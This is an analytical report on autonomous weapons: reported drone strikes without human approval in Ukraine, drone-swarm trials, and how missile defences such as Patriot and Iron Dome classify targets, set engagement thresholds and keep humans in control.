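In June 2026, New Scientist published a claim that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier without a person approving the attacks. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described a single test with ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar and Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. The drones flew several kilometres to an area a person had chosen, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software was supposed to find and attack any target there. They also cut their communications link, so nobody could have stopped them, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

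The evidence that the drones killed anyone is indirect. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), people flew ordinary drones to the area afterwards, saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers near Chasiv Yar. A drone without a link sends back no video of its attack, and Small Wars Journal warns that systems of this kind may leave few records for investigators.

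Kyiv has not confirmed the test. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions, but this does not rule out a one-off test by someone else. The date is also uncertain. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) places the test "during a Ukrainian counteroffensive", but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russia was the attacker at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller local counterattack.

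Even if the whole account is true, the ten drones may not have been a swarm, because the published descriptions do not mention them exchanging information or dividing up targets. If each drone searched alone, this was a small mass attack by highly autonomous drones.

The test happened only once, but that does not prove it failed. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily more effective, but the accounts give no comparison with human pilots. Tom's Hardware points out that Ukraine bans drones from fully autonomous final targeting of people, which would be enough to explain why nobody repeated the test. Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

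The test may not have been the first of its kind either. In 2021 a United Nations panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones were operating without that link at the time, or that they killed anyone.

### Gaza in 2021

Israel's use of drones in Gaza in May 2021 is a stronger candidate for the first combat use of a swarm. New Scientist and Israeli newspapers reported that summer that a company of paratroopers had used groups of small drones in more than 30 operations to find hidden rocket launchers and fighters. People had a larger role than in Swarmer's missions, because the drones mainly searched and soldiers arranged for other weapons to attack what the drones found.

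The reports relied on Israeli military sources and gave few details of how the drones worked together, so it is uncertain whether they were a swarm.

### American trials

American researchers have flown much larger groups, though without live weapons. A 2007 study cited by RUSI predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. In 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School in California controlled 50 drones from one ground station. A year later the Pentagon released about 100 small Perdix drones from fighter jets.

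The most ambitious programme was OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to let a small infantry unit command up to 250 flying and ground robots in a city, where tall buildings block radio signals and lines of sight. DARPA planned to build up in stages, from 50 robots isolating a target within two city blocks for up to half an hour to 250 robots working across eight blocks for several hours.

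The teams held six field experiments, mostly in mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete system, and other companies and universities contributed tactics, sensors and ways of giving orders. The robots had to find printed codes on walls and objects, which stood for hazards, useful information and enemies. An operator chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and the software assigned robots to it, so nobody steered them one by one.

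Raytheon reported that a single operator controlled 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones in the last OFFSET experiment, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The often-quoted figure of 250 was the programme's goal, so Raytheon's figure is a better guide to what one person handled. OFFSET shows that one person can assign tasks to more than a hundred robots in a complicated place. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because no enemy was shooting at the robots and misreading a code had no deadly consequences.

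More recent American trials use far fewer drones but more realistic conditions. CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, leads an initiative called Swarm Forge, in which soldiers and companies meet every quarter to test swarms "under meaningful human command". MeriTalk reported that for one of these events in 2026, vendors had to fly at least four drones at once and complete their missions with poor or no communications. *Pentagon's Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* describes a Swarm Forge video in which one operator hit three targets at the same moment with three armed drones. The strike was real, but one successful demonstration does not show how often such strikes would fail. It also does not show that the drones coordinated in flight, because a person could have given them the same arrival time.

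### One operator, many kinds of vehicle

The Pentagon also wants one operator to command aircraft, boats and ground vehicles from different manufacturers. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize challenge for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026). Commanders would use plain language to describe the effect they want, along with limits, timing and priorities, and the software would turn this into instructions for the vehicles. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the organisations behind the challenge, said the human is "the ethical decision maker" and must always understand what the system is doing and why.

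OpenAI is a partner of two of the competing companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the work, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the drones or choose targets. A mistranslated order could still send drones to the wrong place.

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. Its statement describes software that lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The summary gives no number of vehicles, test conditions or error rates, so for now the announcement is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants. The Pentagon will publish results only when the challenge ends.

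US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the armed services, and would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, but the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress to establish it.

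Vincent obtained the team's timetable of 30 November (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability, when it can begin basic work, by 1 October 2027. This command is separate from the US Army's own autonomous warfare command, which Aviation Week's *Debrief* covered in October. A new headquarters can buy drones faster and train more people to use them, but its creation is not evidence that large swarms work.

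### China and Russia

China has demonstrated large groups of drones but is not publicly known to have used a swarm in combat. The state-owned electronics company CETC announced in 2017 that it had flown 119 small fixed-wing drones together, then a record. In 2020 it released a video of a lorry launching drones from a set of 48 tubes. These demonstrations show that China can launch and fly many drones at once, but it is harder to establish how much the drones decided for themselves, because the company chose what to film.

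Russia has much more combat experience, mostly with mass attacks. RUSI cites evidence that Russia's salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, because Russia lacks software that would let one team plan routes for many drones. Some individual Russian weapons show signs of greater autonomy. Ukraine's military intelligence, which may not be impartial about an enemy's weapon, reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. In April 2026 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", according to AFP. Neither report establishes that Russian drones coordinate with one another.

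### Size, coordination and human control

| Case | Size of group | Coordination | What people did | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Usually 3, up to 8 in combat, 25 in tests | Drones chose order and timing | Set the area and authorised the attack | A Ukrainian officer and the company |
| Chasiv Yar test | 10 | None described | Set the area only | One company's chief executive |
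| Israel in Gaza | Unclear | Few details | Arranged strikes by other weapons | Israeli military sources in the press |
| OFFSET | 130 real and 30 simulated robots | Software divided up the operator's task | Chose tactics, with no live weapons | DARPA and the participating teams |
| Swarm Forge video | 3 | Simultaneous strikes | One operator directed all three | The Pentagon's own video |
| CETC in China | 119 | Flew together | Unclear | The company's announcement |

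The largest groups of drones flew unarmed, and the best-documented armed ones had three to eight drones. No publicly documented case involves a hundred or more drones making decisions among themselves and using live weapons against an enemy. Results from one kind of trial do not carry over easily to another. For example, Swarmer's drones at one stage overloaded their network by exchanging too much information, even in small groups.

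The coordination that soldiers have described in combat is also modest. Two bomber drones deciding which goes first requires much less coordination than the hundred drones in Budapest needed, though the Budapest drones did not have to decide whether something was a trench with soldiers in it. In most accounts from Ukraine, a person controls the choice of targets, but these accounts come from the company and the soldiers who use its software. Only Kokhanovskyy's account describes a group of drones killing people without anyone approving the targets.

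## How does a missile defence system decide what to shoot at?

Drones that attack without a person approving each target are rare and disputed, but missile defences have for decades had a setting that lets them fire without that approval. Armed forces have also published more about how missile defences choose targets than about how drones do. The US Army's field manual on air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), describes an engagement in much the same six steps as those given earlier, from detection to assessment. Each step has its own criteria, and different people set them.

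Suppose someone fires a rocket towards a town about nine kilometres away. It leaves the ground at 300 metres per second, at an angle of 45 degrees.

### Forming a track

The first criterion applies before the launch, because someone has to choose where to point the radar. Patriot's radar covers only one sector of the sky, and battalion headquarters normally assigns each battery its sector. If the rocket comes from another direction, the battery depends on other radars to detect it.

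A single radar reflection could come from birds, rain or electronic noise, so the software waits for several reflections that fit one moving object. If the radar looks once a second, the rocket's next reflection should come from about 300 metres further along its path. The software searches a small area around that point and adds any reflection it finds there to the track. If the area is too small, the software loses objects that turn, and if it is too large, it can confuse two objects that pass close together. The manufacturer's engineers usually choose these values.

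According to the US Army manual *FM 44-100-2*, Patriot's radar searches for, detects, classifies, identifies and tracks targets, and also guides the interceptors. Other systems of Patriot's generation needed as many as nine radars for this work. Having one radar makes a battery easier to move, but a fault in that radar can affect every later step.

### Classifying and identifying it

The system now has to classify the track, and then identify it as friendly or hostile. Speed alone is not enough to classify the rocket, since an airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second. Its path is more useful, but the rocket can still look briefly like an aircraft. At the top of its arc, about 2,300 metres up, it is flying level at 212 metres per second. It falls only 5 metres in the next second but more than 120 metres in the next five, so a few more seconds of tracking would make the classification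 much more reliable. Engineers set the software's limits on speed and path using what intelligence services know about enemy weapons.

Choosing a target is harder with long-range ballistic missiles. The Israeli news site Ynet explains that such a missile breaks apart in space, leaving dozens of pieces in flight, and that the defence has to find the warhead among them. The US Army calls this task discrimination, which also includes telling real missiles from decoys.

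To identify the rocket, the system sends an IFF query and gets no reply. It also compares the track with the corridors set aside for civilian and friendly aircraft, and finds the rocket outside them. These results don't prove that the object is hostile, since an off-course airliner with a broken transponder could produce the same ones. Staff officers decide in advance how to combine such clues and record the rules in a document called an identification matrix. A Patriot crew can choose whether the software or a person makes the identification.

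### Predicting where it will land

Systems such as Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, also calculate where a rocket will land. They do not fire at it if nothing there needs protection, which saves many interceptors.

Without air resistance, the calculation needs only school physics. If *v* is the launch speed, *θ* the launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), then:

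distance = v² sin(2θ) / g = 300² × 1 / 9.81 ≈ 9,170 metres

flight time = 2v sin(θ) / g = 2 × 300 × 0.707 / 9.81 ≈ 43 seconds

The distance a rocket travels depends on the square of its speed, so a small percentage error in speed causes about twice that percentage error in distance. A rocket travelling 1 per cent faster than estimated, at 303 metres per second, would land about 184 metres further on. An error of one degree in the launch angle would move the landing point by only about 6 metres, because 45 degrees gives the greatest range and nearby angles give almost the same. An error of one degree in compass direction would move it about 160 metres sideways.

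Suppose the protected zone around the town begins 9,300 metres from the launcher. The software predicts that the rocket will fall 130 metres short, in a field, so the battery does not fire. If the speed used in the prediction was 1 per cent too low, the rocket will land about 60 metres inside the zone. The air force can allow for this error by adding a 200-metre margin to the zone, but the battery will then also fire at rockets that would have fallen harmlessly in the extra strip. Engineers can tell commanders how large the error is likely to be, but commanders have to decide how many interceptors to use to guard against it.

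The prediction also improves as the rocket flies. The table shows the effect of the same 1 per cent speed error at different moments in the flight, assuming the radar knows the rocket's position exactly.

| Time since launch | Error in landing point | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 184 metres | 43 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 109 metres | 33 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 53 metres | 23 seconds |
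| 30 seconds | 17 metres | 13 seconds |

Waiting gives the defence a better prediction but less time to act on it. Real software also has to account for wind, the rocket motor's burn time, and air resistance, which makes rockets land well short of the distance the simple formula predicts.

This test saved Israel money during its eight-day campaign in Gaza in 2012. Iron Dome deliberately did not fire at 875 of 1,506 rockets, or 58 per cent, according to figures from the Israeli analyst Yiftah Shapir cited in *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* (Block, 2017). Shapir put the cost of an interceptor at $45,000 to $50,000, and a battery sometimes fires two at one rocket.

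The test works for rockets and ballistic missiles, which follow a predictable arc once their motors stop. A cruise missile or a drone can turn at any time, so its destination is much harder to predict from its present course. For cruise missiles, planners instead work out how far from the defended place a missile must be intercepted to prevent damage. The US Army calls this distance the keep-out range.

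### Ranking threats and choosing an interceptor

If several rockets are heading for the town, the system has to rank them. It uses their predicted impact points and arrival times, but people also have to specify what they most want to protect.

The American military starts deciding what to shoot at long before an attack, by choosing which places to defend. Commanders nominate important places, and planners rank them by how much the mission depends on them, how easily an attack could put them out of action and how likely an attack is. The joint force commander then approves a list of places to defend. Each place gets a level of protection, which for ballistic missiles runs from level 0, with no active defence, to level 4, a nearly leak-proof defence with two layers of interceptors. *FM 3-01* assumes that there will never be enough batteries to defend every important place. A system may therefore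 track and classify a missile correctly and still let it through because the missile's target is not on the list.

Next, the software pairs each threat with a launcher and an interceptor. According to *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an undated article in the trade publication Defense Update, Iron Dome computes more than 800 possible interceptions for each target within a few seconds. It looks for one that destroys the rocket outside the protected area, keeps out of no-fire zones, limits the damage from debris and does not endanger friendly aircraft. People set most of these limits beforehand by drawing the zones on a map.

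### Firing and checking the result

Once the system has a target and a plan, someone must have the authority to fire. The US Army uses the term "kill chain" for the linked commanders who can authorise an engagement under the rules of engagement. Its manual calls for delegating this authority to the lowest possible level, because a request to a distant headquarters takes time. American practice with Patriot moved away from such delegation after the system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The US Air Force took over the authority to fire and still held it in 2017, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army for more than 35 years.

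Commanders also choose how many interceptors to use. In a salvo, a battery fires two almost at once. In a ripple, it fires them at set intervals. In shoot-look-shoot, it fires one, checks the result and fires again only if the first missed.

Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Firing one interceptor at each target lets 30 per cent of targets through, while firing two lets through 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. That would meet the Army manual's example goal of letting through less than 10 per cent. A salvo always uses two interceptors per target. Shoot-look-shoot gives the same protection with an average of 1.3, but only when there is time for a second shot. The calculation also assumes that the two misses are independent. If the first interceptor missed because the software misjudged the target's path, the second will probably miss too.

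Interceptors do some of the target selection themselves. Iron Dome's Tamir missile flies to a calculated point, finds the rocket with its own sensor and explodes close by. Patriot's PAC-3 missile also switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, but has to hit its target directly. The seeker can home in on a different object from the one the radar was tracking, as happened in one of the 2003 shootdowns.

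After sensors assess the result of a shot, the battery may fire again or engage a more urgent target. During a large attack, for example, a Patriot battery may skip the second shot of a ripple to engage a higher-priority missile.

### How four systems divide the work

Phalanx, Patriot, Aegis and Iron Dome all follow these steps, but they differ in what triggers a shot and in what happens if the operator does nothing.

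| System | What triggers an engagement | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx** | An object is approaching within the set speed range, on a path that will hit the ship | Switches on automatic mode, then watches and can stop the gun |
| **Patriot, semi-automatic** | A track's classification and identification make it a valid target | Approves each engagement, or the system does not fire |
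| **Patriot, automatic** | The same | Can stop an engagement or abort the missile in flight, or the system fires |
| **Aegis** | A track meets the rules loaded for the ship's situation | Approves engagements, or supervises them in full automatic mode |
| **Iron Dome** | A rocket's predicted landing point is in a protected area | Approves or supervises, depending on the source |

Phalanx has the simplest trigger, but the British government has described its operator's role confusingly. In a 2014 statement to Parliament, which Bode and Watts quote, a defence minister said that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This seems to contradict the gun's automatic mode, unless "authorise" means switching that mode on. In that case, one authorisation can cover several targets that nobody has yet seen.

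Crews on Aegis ships can write conditional rules, called doctrine statements, that set how the system treats tracks with a certain speed, height or direction. This gives them more influence over the criteria than Phalanx crews have. Two ships with identical equipment may therefore respond differently to the same aircraft.

Sources disagree about the operator's role in Iron Dome. According to Defense Update, a person is in the loop because the system proposes a plan and "requests the operator's permission to launch the missiles". The operator can approve the plan, choose another or assign a particular launcher.

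Block classifies Iron Dome as an automated, human-supervised weapon, in which the machine selects and engages targets. People can activate the system and override it, which puts them "on the loop". But Block also calls Iron Dome "human-in-the-loop" technology in the article's summary, so the label is not reliable evidence of the human role. Bode and Watts quote a third description, from Human Rights Watch in 2012, in which people accept or override the computer's plan within seconds, if they are involved at all.

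Iron Dome may have both settings, as Patriot does. Defense Update describes a demonstration, and a crew facing hundreds of rockets might work differently. The company that made the control centre says it has places for two interception officers, a commander, a system officer and an officer who follows the overall situation. That suggests people have a real role in firing decisions, but it does not show whether the system fires if nobody presses a button. Israel's air force could settle the question by publishing which setting it uses and when.

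### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond Hawk, an earlier American air defence missile. The computer gave more help, but a person still approved each shot. The automatic mode was so different that Hawley asked an engineer at the main contractor where its decision rules came from. The engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

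Safeguard needed a person's permission to begin, but the computer then ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon". It would have engaged objects at the edge of space, where there are no airliners. In a nuclear war, a missed warhead could destroy a city, while an interceptor wasted on a harmless object would hardly matter. Under those conditions, it would be right to set criteria that accept many false engagements to avoid missing one warhead.

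Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and helicopters. Mistakes in classification and identification are more likely there, and a false engagement can kill a friendly crew. Hawley calls the automatic rules "brittle" in this setting, meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. People can sometimes resolve such cases, but Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the choice of target without stopping the process.

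When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in each step of the engagement. But he thinks the Army came out of the war too confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

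Ballistic missiles and aircraft therefore call for different levels of automation, and one battery may have to deal with both at once. By 2003, batteries could run in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. This seems a sensible compromise, but it depends heavily on correct classification. If the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, it also applies the ballistic missile firing rules to that aircraft.

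The link to Safeguard rests on Hawley's memory, decades later, of one engineer's answer. His criticism does not depend on that link, because the automatic mode would be just as badly suited to crowded airspace if the company had written it from scratch. Some of what he describes may have changed since 2017. In 2020 the Army was preparing to introduce IBCS, a new command system that different kinds of air defence units can share.

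### Choosing interceptors in Israel in 2026

Israel's missile defence has several layers. Arrow intercepts ballistic missiles at the greatest height, some of them in space. David's Sling covers the middle layer, and Iron Dome the lowest. When two layers can reach the same missile, something has to determine which one fires.

The choice of interceptor is "largely automated", according to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026). The air defence network makes it under an Israeli Air Force policy based on interceptor stocks, which batteries are active and other operational matters. None of these criteria describe the incoming missile, so the same missile on the same path could be met by an Arrow one day and a David's Sling a few days later because stocks had fallen.

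Using David's Sling instead of Arrow saves Arrow interceptors for later attacks, but David's Sling intercepts missiles at a lower altitude, so more debris falls on Israeli territory. Arrow intercepts missiles outside the atmosphere, where most of the debris burns up on the way down or lands outside Israel. It also destroys a missile with a cluster warhead before the warhead can scatter its small bombs.

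In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian ballistic missiles hit the cities of Arad and Dimona. The Israeli military admitted that it had fired David's Sling interceptors at them and missed. It identified the missiles as Qaders, a type David's Sling had shot down before. The system was originally designed to stop cruise missiles, rockets and short-range ballistic missiles. The military had begun to use it more widely after it intercepted several Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025 and its manufacturer, Rafael, upgraded it.

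A senior air force official told Israel's Channel 12 that there had been "a series of malfunctions" but no systemic failure and no operational error. He said Israel was intercepting about 92 per cent of missiles and the chance of success was "a statistical issue". By then, Iran had fired more than 400 ballistic missiles in the war. If the 92 per cent applied to all of them, about 32 would have got through, so two serious hits would not be surprising.

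But that figure combines the results of every layer, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether the policy chose the right interceptor. That would require separate success rates for Arrow and David's Sling against this type of missile, and the number of Arrows left in stock. A security official told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that Arrow 3 was still the ideal choice, and that missiles from Iran had to be intercepted outside the atmosphere, however much Israel improved David's Sling. The government denied running short of interceptors, although the military acknowledged changing its interception strategy.

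Israeli officials also said that money was not the main consideration. Published prices are too inconsistent to show how much a cheaper choice would save. All Israel News gives about $320,000 for a David's Sling interceptor and $650,000 for an Arrow 3. Ynet, citing Bloomberg, gives about $1 million and $3 million. The $320,000 figure is a conversion from one million shekels, so someone may have confused shekels with dollars.

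Ynet also reports that Israel's systems "are not automatic" and that crews have to make decisions in fractions of a second. This appears to contradict the account of a largely automated choice, but the two may refer to different decisions. Software could pick the interceptor while a person still approves the launch, in which case that person has very little time to question the software's choice. When Arrow misses a missile in space, the crew of a lower-altitude system may also have to decide quickly whether to make a second attempt.

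Israel has since improved the middle layer, David's Sling. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel boosts David's Sling capabilities to withstand weeks of missile attacks*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a November 2026 upgrade that extended the system's range. The air force's head of air defence investigations told Bloomberg that Israel could now counter a wider range of ballistic missiles. More missiles will therefore come within reach of two layers, and the choice between them will depend on the policy more often. The air force operates the system, and no attack has yet publicly tested its claim.

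Israel is also developing Arrow 4 to replace the older Arrow 2. *Israel's Arrow 4 Next-Generation Missile Defense Interceptor Has Been Tested* (Newdick, 2026) reported its first successful flight test on 2 December. The announcement did not reveal what the target was or whether the test included an interception.

### What machine learning has added

There is little public evidence that machine learning changed how these systems chose targets in 2025 or 2026. The Jerusalem Post's account of the David's Sling upgrade mentions its greater range but not machine learning. All Israel News quotes the military on "new capabilities" from Rafael's earlier upgrade without explaining them.

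Automation on this scale does not require machine learning. Iron Dome can compare 800 possible interceptions with ordinary equations and a scoring rule, and a program can choose between Arrow and David's Sling by checking how many interceptors are left and which batteries are active. In 2017, Block described Iron Dome as unable to learn or to make discretionary decisions.

Officials also use "artificial intelligence" loosely. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that many American weapons had contained it 15 to 20 years earlier, when most of their software followed hand-written rules. An official who says a new interceptor uses artificial intelligence may therefore not mean that any part of it learned from data.

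Machine learning could plausibly help pick out a warhead among dozens of fragments, because good rules for this are hard to write. But real attacks provide few examples to train on, and an enemy can change its missiles or decoys. To show that machine learning helps, a manufacturer could publish tests of the same defence with and without the learned software, including tests against missiles that were not in the training data.

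## How are engagement criteria set, and can they be tested?

Before a defence can fire, someone has to decide how closely a track must resemble a missile. Broader criteria lead to more false engagements but fewer missed ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, offers a way to choose how broad the criteria should be.

### Choosing a threshold

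Suppose software uses a track's speed, height and path to score how much it resembles a missile. Aircraft score 40 on average and missiles 70. Scores vary within each group because radar measurements are imprecise and some aircraft fly fast and steeply. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of aircraft score between 30 and 50, and two-thirds of missiles between 60 and 80. The two curves overlap. The system fires at anything that scores above a threshold.

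| Threshold | Aircraft it would fire at | Missiles it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 55 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 65 | 0.6% | 31% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is and how common aircraft and missiles are. Both considerations go into one ratio:

R = (cost of a false engagement × number of aircraft) / (cost of a missed engagement × number of missiles)

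The system should fire when the track's score is more than R times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft. For these two curves, that gives:

best threshold = 55 + 3.33 × ln(R)

If the two errors are equally bad and there are as many missiles as aircraft, R is 1 and the threshold is 55, halfway between the averages. The threshold drops to 45 if missing a missile is 20 times as bad as hitting an aircraft, and rises to 65 if hitting an aircraft is 20 times as bad as missing a missile. Every threshold implies such a ratio, though commanders may never write it down. With equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, a crew that uses a threshold of 45 is acting as if missing one missile were as bad as hitting 20 aircraft.

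Friendly aircraft usually far outnumber missiles. If there are 1,000 aircraft for every missile, and missing a missile is still counted as 20 times as bad as firing at a friendly aircraft, the best threshold is 68. The system then misses 42 per cent of missiles and still fires at two or three aircraft for every incoming missile. No commander would be happy with that, but every other threshold gives a worse result when the two errors are weighted this way.

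Better evidence can reduce both errors. If a more precise radar halves the spread of the scores, the best threshold is about 58. The system would then miss fewer than 1 per cent of missiles and fire at about one aircraft in 7,700. A few more seconds of tracking or a reliable IFF reply can also make aircraft and missiles easier to tell apart.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined how Patriot performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending.

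Suppose that one sortie in 10,000 produced a false missile track. This rate is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

false alarms = 41,000 / 10,000 = 4.1

share of alarms that are false = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

The software would be right about 99.99 per cent of flights, and almost a third of its missile alarms would still be false. The share changes quickly with the error rate:

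| Sorties that produce a false missile track | False alarms | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |

The calculation assumes that the software detected all nine missiles, that each missile or faulty sortie raised one alarm, and that every sortie carried the same risk. It also counts each sortie once, although many batteries could have seen the same aircraft. If each of the coalition's roughly 60 batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. The Defense Science Board also puts the possible number "in the millions". An error rate of one in 10,000 observations would produce about 246 false tracks.

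The 246 false tracks would probably cluster around a few aircraft. A jet with a broken transponder looks unidentified to every battery it passes, so 60 batteries do not give it 60 independent chances of being identified correctly. Several batteries could also track each real missile, so it would be wrong to compare the 246 false tracks with nine missiles.

In the war itself, Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, so two of those eleven targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but with only two cases the underlying risk could have been several times higher or lower.

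The board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and said heavy missile attacks would require such a design. If 400 missiles arrived on a day with 400 friendly flights, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce only 0.04 false alarms, compared with 400 real ones. Criteria that suit one war could therefore be dangerous in another. The board recommended giving operators more control, and expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time.

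### Limits beyond the target profile

Commanders can also reduce the risk without changing what counts as a missile, for example by limiting when the system may fire by itself. Suppose that in Iraq a warning had preceded each of the nine missiles, and that crews had used automatic mode for only ten minutes after each warning. Automatic mode would then have been on for 90 minutes in 30 days, or 0.2 per cent of the time. If false tracks were spread evenly over the month, the expected number in automatic mode would fall from 4.1 to less than 0.01. But a late warning could leave the battery unable to fire in time.

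A limit on how many targets a battery may fire at restricts the number of false engagements that flawed criteria can cause. If a person has to renew the battery's permission after every two targets, a flaw can cause at most two false engagements before the battery has to stop and wait. During a large attack, the same limit could stop the battery when it needs to keep firing.

Limits on area include no-fire zones, kill boxes and safe corridors for friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors after the Iraq shootdowns. A corridor protects only aircraft that stay inside it, which a damaged aircraft may be unable to do. Every battery also needs an up-to-date map. The board said that links between air defence systems in 2003 were so poor that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". News of a changed corridor might therefore not have reached every crew.

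Weapon control orders set how much a crew must know about an aircraft before firing. American doctrine uses three:

| Order | What crews may fire at | If nobody can identify an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons free** | Anything they have not identified as friendly | They may fire |
| **Weapons tight** | Only what they have identified as hostile | They may not fire |
| **Weapons hold** | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | They may not fire unless it appears to be attacking them |

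The weapons free and weapons tight orders differ mainly in what a crew may do when information is missing. If 1 per cent of the 41,000 coalition sorties had failed to answer an IFF query, 410 flights would have looked unidentified. Under weapons free, a crew could have fired at any of these aircraft unless something else showed it was friendly, while under weapons tight the crew would have needed more than a missing reply. The real failure rate is not public, but the board found that the IFF system "performed very poorly" and that training exercises had already revealed the problem.

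Even weapons hold does not fully protect friendly aircraft, because crews may still fire in self-defence. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. If the software misclassifies a friendly jet as such a missile, the crew believes it is under attack and may fire. This happened with a British Tornado because the criteria for identifying these missiles were too broad.

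Software needs defaults for missing information too. If the radar briefly loses a track's height, the program can use the last known value, estimate a new one or leave the track unclassified. If a drone's camera cannot tell whether a vehicle is a tank or a lorry, the drone can skip it, look again or refer the decision to a person. The last option requires a working link, so the drone also needs a default for when it has none. A cautious default usually leads to more missed targets, which people may accept more readily from an attacking drone than from a system defending a city against an incoming missile.

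### Written rules and learned criteria

A hand-written rule might classify a track as a missile if it is flying faster than 300 metres per second, descending more steeply than 20 degrees and heading within 5 degrees of a defended place. These numbers are made up, but anyone who reads such a rule can work out which friendly aircraft would meet it, such as a fighter diving at high speed towards its own airfield. Testers can also try values just above and below each limit.

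Rules like this have sharp cutoffs. A track at 301 metres per second meets the speed condition and one at 299 does not, even if the radar cannot reliably tell the two speeds apart. Conditions that each look sensible may also, in combination, describe an aircraft making an ordinary landing.

A drone cannot distinguish a parked tank from a parked lorry by speed, height or heading, so it needs criteria based on appearance. Software usually learns these from labelled images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test such systems. It warns that learned models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate, and that training twice on the same data can produce different models. Test results for one model may therefore not apply to another trained on the same images.

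Learned classifiers usually give a confidence score, for example 0.9 for "tank". People then set a minimum score for an attack, which raises the threshold problem again. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right. Out of 1,000 objects that score 0.9, about 900 should be tanks. If only 700 are, the classifier is overconfident, and a commander who thought they were accepting one error in ten would get three in ten.

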